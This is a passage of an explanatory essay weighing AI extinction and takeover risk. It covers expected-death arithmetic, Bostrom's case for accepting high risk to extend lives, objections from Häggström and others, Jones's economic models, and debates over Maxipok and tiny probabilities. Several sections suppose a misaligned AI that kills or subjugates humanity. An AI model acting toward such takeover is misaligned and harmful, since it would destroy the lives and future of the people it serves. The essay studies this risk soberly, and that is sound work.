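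| Shiller's replacement view | **Very bad:** everyone pays the highest price and nobody benefits | **Mixed:** better lives follow, but at a cost his principle doesn't allow | **Neutral:** he sees no inherent harm in an earlier end, but no better lives follow |

No view in the table rates either kind of violent extinction as simply good or neutral, though the Gaia Liberation Front might. Premise 5 is most open to challenge in the "mixed" cells, because someone could weigh the good against the bad and find the good greater. In the middle column, that conclusion depends on the successors really being valuable. Nobody could ensure that an AI attack ended in the middle column rather than the left one, and an AI willing to kill everyone is unlikely to care whether what comes next is good.

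## Weighing the risk against what is gained by taking it

To find the expected number of deaths from a risk, multiply the number of people it would kill by its probability. The middle forecaster gives extinction through AI aggression a 2.25 per cent chance. The world's population has now reached about 8.3 billion, so the expected number is

0.0225 × 8.3 billion ≈ 187 million

This leaves out people who die in a takeover that others survive. The same forecaster gives a takeover of any kind a 9 per cent chance, and Greenblatt expects one to kill half of humanity on average, which gives

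0.09 × 0.5 × 8.3 billion ≈ 374 million

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, delaying it by a few years would mean that many people die whom it could have saved. Some people think this makes the risk worth taking.

### Extinction and survival under AI rule

The sums above include only deaths. On a further-loss view, extinction also destroys humanity's future, and a takeover may destroy most of that future even if people survive. Suppose the future is worth ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. The table gives losses in billions of present lives, assuming that a third of people die in takeovers with survivors, as Greenblatt's average of a half implies.

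| What counts | Loss if everyone dies | Loss if some people survive a takeover | Expected loss for the middle forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.37 |
| Deaths and the future, which survivors keep | 91.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Deaths and the future, 90% of which survivors lose | 91.3 | 77.5 | 7.3 |

In the bottom row, surviving under AI rule is 85 per cent as bad as extinction. It is also three times as likely, so it makes up more than two thirds of the expected loss. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a misaligned AI that creates a future of almost no value but conserves humans the way we have conserved giant pandas. They count this as an existential catastrophe.

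Someone who cares only about people who exist now would see that outcome differently. If the AI looked after the survivors well, they might lose very little, and some might live longer and better than they do today. If it kept them in misery, survival could be worse than extinction.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest argument for taking the risk. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make people worry about that risk, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The argument takes a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

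Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 per cent.

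A critic misread Bostrom's paper as calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, given its assumptions, and that it ignores many important factors. His fuller models add some of these factors. The table applies his assumptions one after another to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Launching is better if the risk is below |
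|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra life | 61% |

Discounting matters so much because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the full 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 years now, while the 40 years people already have are worth 18. The last row assumes a mild degree of risk aversion, which Bostrom takes from health economics, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

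The pessimist, who puts the chance of extinction at 57.6 per cent, would launch under every row's assumptions except the second's. The middle forecaster would launch under all of them. But none of these rows includes the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of this trade-off, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

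(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. The formula gives the following waiting times.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
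| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls are proportional, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 50 per cent down to 45 per cent. Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and can also be short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. According to this model, someone who faces a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and expects it to fall by only 1 per cent each year, should launch at once.

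Discounting lengthens some of these waits. At 3 per cent a year, the nine-year wait in the second row becomes about eleven years. Expecting a better life after the launch generally shortens the waits, and diminishing returns lengthen them again.

Bostrom's more realistic models have two stages. Before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. The best pause then often lasts between a few months and a few years and comes just before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, people should deploy it sooner when it keeps passing and later when it keeps failing.

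The simple model overstates how many people a short delay would kill. It assumes a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, a year, which would be more than 200 million deaths. The actual figure is 62 million, or about 0.75 per cent, because the average person is fairly young and most deaths come later in life. Using realistic death rates for each age would mean far fewer deaths in the first years of waiting, so the best waits in the table would be longer.

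### Objections to Bostrom's argument

People might find treatments for ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Bostrom accepts that this would justify longer delays and models a sharp fall in death rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If medicine had already cut the yearly death rate to one in 200, the best wait before launch would grow from 9 years to 24, by which time the risk would be about 4 per cent.

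The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. A failed launch might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, and a successful one might give a few powerful people control over everyone else. Either possibility makes launching less attractive. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable risk of *misalignment* could be above 97 per cent.

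The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the argument ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to them. Suppose we add the value of humanity's future to both sides of the comparison, and assume that this future would be just as good and as secure without superintelligence. If that future is worth ten times as much as the remaining lives of everyone alive, launching now beats never launching only when the risk is below 76 per cent. If it is worth 100 times as much, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. With 10^16 future lives, it is about 0.003 per cent.

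How much we value future people matters even more in deciding how long to delay. Greenblatt estimates that an expanding civilisation would lose well under a billionth of the resources within its reach by pausing for up to a year. On the total view, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by even one in a billion. If only present people count, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile, assuming that the risk starts at 10 per cent and people die at today's rate.

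Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks ethics may be complicated enough that it helps to work out one part at a time, and he left the impersonal view for later work. Häggström calls the paper's statement that it considers only the person-affecting view a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part first, when a policymaker might act on it.

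A related objection is that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They may want their grandchildren to have children, or not want the world to end. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and expects it to roughly cancel out, because old people who love their grandchildren would prefer to wait and young people who love their grandparents would prefer to hurry. But this leaves out concern for people not yet born. He also argues that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people can care more about the present and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

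The surgery comparison makes it easy to miss that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked the 8.3 billion people whose lives a launch would risk. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. He expects most people to turn down living to 1,000 if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse.

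A launch would also suit some people much better than others. An 85-year-old will probably die during a ten-year delay, but a healthy 20-year-old has about a 99 per cent chance of living through it. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and should prefer an earlier date. In his view, giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours speed. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy would reach the opposite conclusion, because the young would be risking the years that matter most. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks old age seems less valuable mainly due to the illness and loneliness that often come with it. His models also assume that everybody receives the longer life, but whether they would depends on who controls the technology.

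Another critic points out that the arithmetic treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as the certain killing of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom answers that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance of surviving. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the models leave out.

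Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He warns that a badly designed pause could move development into military projects or to less cooperative countries, or could turn into a permanent ban. He is more favourable to a leading company using some of its lead to pause for extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### Growth, risk and longer lives

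Economists have studied the same choice with wealth as the main benefit. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones estimates that an extra year of life is worth about six times the average American's yearly consumption. In this model, people should keep using the AI until that ratio rises to ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

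How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last (logarithmic utility), they should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times higher, and the chance of extinction over that period would be about one in three. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk would be 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

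Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. A higher γ (gamma) means that extra consumption loses value faster.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For someone with a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies a far larger risk. As Jones explains, longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

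This is also why Bostrom reaches such high thresholds, since almost all the benefit in his simplest model is extra life. The middle forecaster's 2.25 per cent falls between the two lower figures in the first column, so if AI offered only wealth, that forecaster would take the risk with a γ of 2 and refuse it with a γ of 3. If AI were also likely to double everyone's lifespan, the forecaster would readily take the risk.

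In Jones's model, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because people would be risking a longer and more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, putting more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result assumes that the alternative to using the AI now is never having the longer lives. If people could wait for a safer version, later generations could live longer without most of the risk.

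Jones acknowledges that a delay might be best while safety work is still lowering the risk. He also notes that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and that many people think the chance of extinction is worse. Counting it as worse would lower the thresholds.

### What prevention is worth to people alive now

People can spend money on making advanced AI safer, whether or not they should build it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per head.

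The best amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money would remove. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones varied the assumptions in ten million simulations, with the initial risk ranging from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in a third, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

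None of this counts future generations. But the results rest on guesses about what safety spending achieves, and nobody knows how much risk the first billion dollars would remove, let alone a year's GDP. Jones makes a good case that a risk of 1 per cent would justify a large budget, provided there were something effective to spend it on.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the method that the US government applies to things like road safety to assess a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The programme would cost less than $400 billion. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and so save about 181,500 American lives on average.

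Using a low value of $7 million per life, they get a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start, that the benefit arrives only after ten years, and that its value shrinks by 7 per cent a year:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would be worth its cost for them alone. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With a more typical value of life and a lower discount rate as well, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

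The weakest number is their estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that might be ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This claim is modest, but it is still a judgement. Most of the money would go to fighting pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI. On their most cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000.

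Shulman and Thornley prefer this cost-benefit argument to the one from future generations. The latter, they think, would require a government to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, because it treats losing the future as overwhelmingly bad. The government might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, which voters would reject. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it reflects what living people would pay, and Shulman and Thornley expect policies based on it to reduce existential risk almost as much. Critics reply that a government can care about future generations without giving them unlimited weight, and can use both arguments. Shulman and Thornley largely agree, and would add to the analysis whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the distant future.

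### Should reducing existential risk come first?

Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view, on which the future matters far more than anything that happens to the present generation. In 2003 he argued that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok for people trying to do good impartially, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

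MacAskill and Assadi argue that this rule can lead people to make the future worse. They imagine that terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is worth 100 without such a government, the expected values are

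- no world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

A follower of Maxipok would choose the world government because it makes survival more likely. In their terms, the choice has an existential impact of +1, from the lower risk of catastrophe, and a trajectory impact of −5, from the worse future that follows. Protection against AI could involve a similar trade-off. Suppose the middle forecaster could halve the 9 per cent chance of a takeover by giving one government permanent control of all advanced AI, but doing so would make the future 10 per cent worse. If a takeover would leave nothing of value, the expected value would fall from 91 to about 86.

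The rule would be safe if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, since people could then do little good except by avoiding the worthless ones. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to believe this. One is that any decent civilisation might eventually discover what is best and pursue it, though people in power could learn what is right and not care. Another is that there might be an upper limit to how good the future can be, which most surviving civilisations would almost reach. But futures could still differ enormously, because there may be no limit to how bad they can be.

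The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, in which case almost every other future would be worth very little compared with the best one. It is unclear whether this is true. Even if it is, different groups could divide up the resources of space, and how good the future is would depend on how much went to groups with good aims.

They think it reasonably likely that some institutions or divisions of power will become permanent this century, perhaps because AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. If so, people can improve the distant future by influencing who holds power and how society treats digital minds, as well as by preventing catastrophes.

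A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replies that most harmful arrangements of this kind would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. They would then count as existential catastrophes, which people following Maxipok would already try to prevent. This reply works well for permanent tyranny or AI rule, but not for the world government example, where the future loses only 5 per cent of its value. The commenter objects more strongly to the summary than to the paper, partly because the paper makes clear that it is replacing Bostrom's rule of thumb with a more precise version.

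### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

In 2013 Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the multiplication is correct:

10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8

or 100 million lives. Many people nevertheless feel that something has gone wrong when such a small chance outweighs the certain rescue of a million people.

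Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such calculations often use cumulative risk, the chance of extinction over humanity's entire future, when a precaution taken today mostly affects near-term risk. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in each of the next ten centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise the chance of surviving all ten only from about 11 to 13 per cent. Lowering cumulative risk even slightly can therefore be much harder than it sounds.

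Large numbers of possible future lives can also support either launching superintelligence or delaying it. If superintelligence would make 10^58 lives possible, and humanity would otherwise have 10^16, someone who compares only the expected number of lives should prefer launching it to never having it, even if it were almost certain to kill everyone. The same person should accept very long delays to make it safer. Most people would reject launching it at those odds. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future of 100 billion free and happy people, and think no better future would justify giving that one up and taking a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction.

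The simple remedy of ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million, can rule out precautions that together matter a great deal. If a million separate precautions each lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, someone who ignored each of them would miss the chance to lower it by about one in 1,000 altogether. Governments already act on risks of around one in a million in aviation safety.

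Another remedy is to cap how good an outcome can be, so that no possible gain is large enough to justify an almost certain disaster. But the value a new civilisation adds would then depend, oddly, on how much good already exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and on alien planets. And without a matching cap on how bad an outcome can be, a tiny chance of a universe full of suffering could make human extinction look desirable.

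The probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny on most of the estimates people defend. Even the sceptic's 0.06 per cent is about one in 1,600. But the difference one person can make may be tiny. A researcher whose career lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight people now alive, on average. Someone who cares only about deaths among people now alive can compare this career with other ways of saving eight people, without deciding what a one in a billion chance of saving 10^16 future lives is worth.
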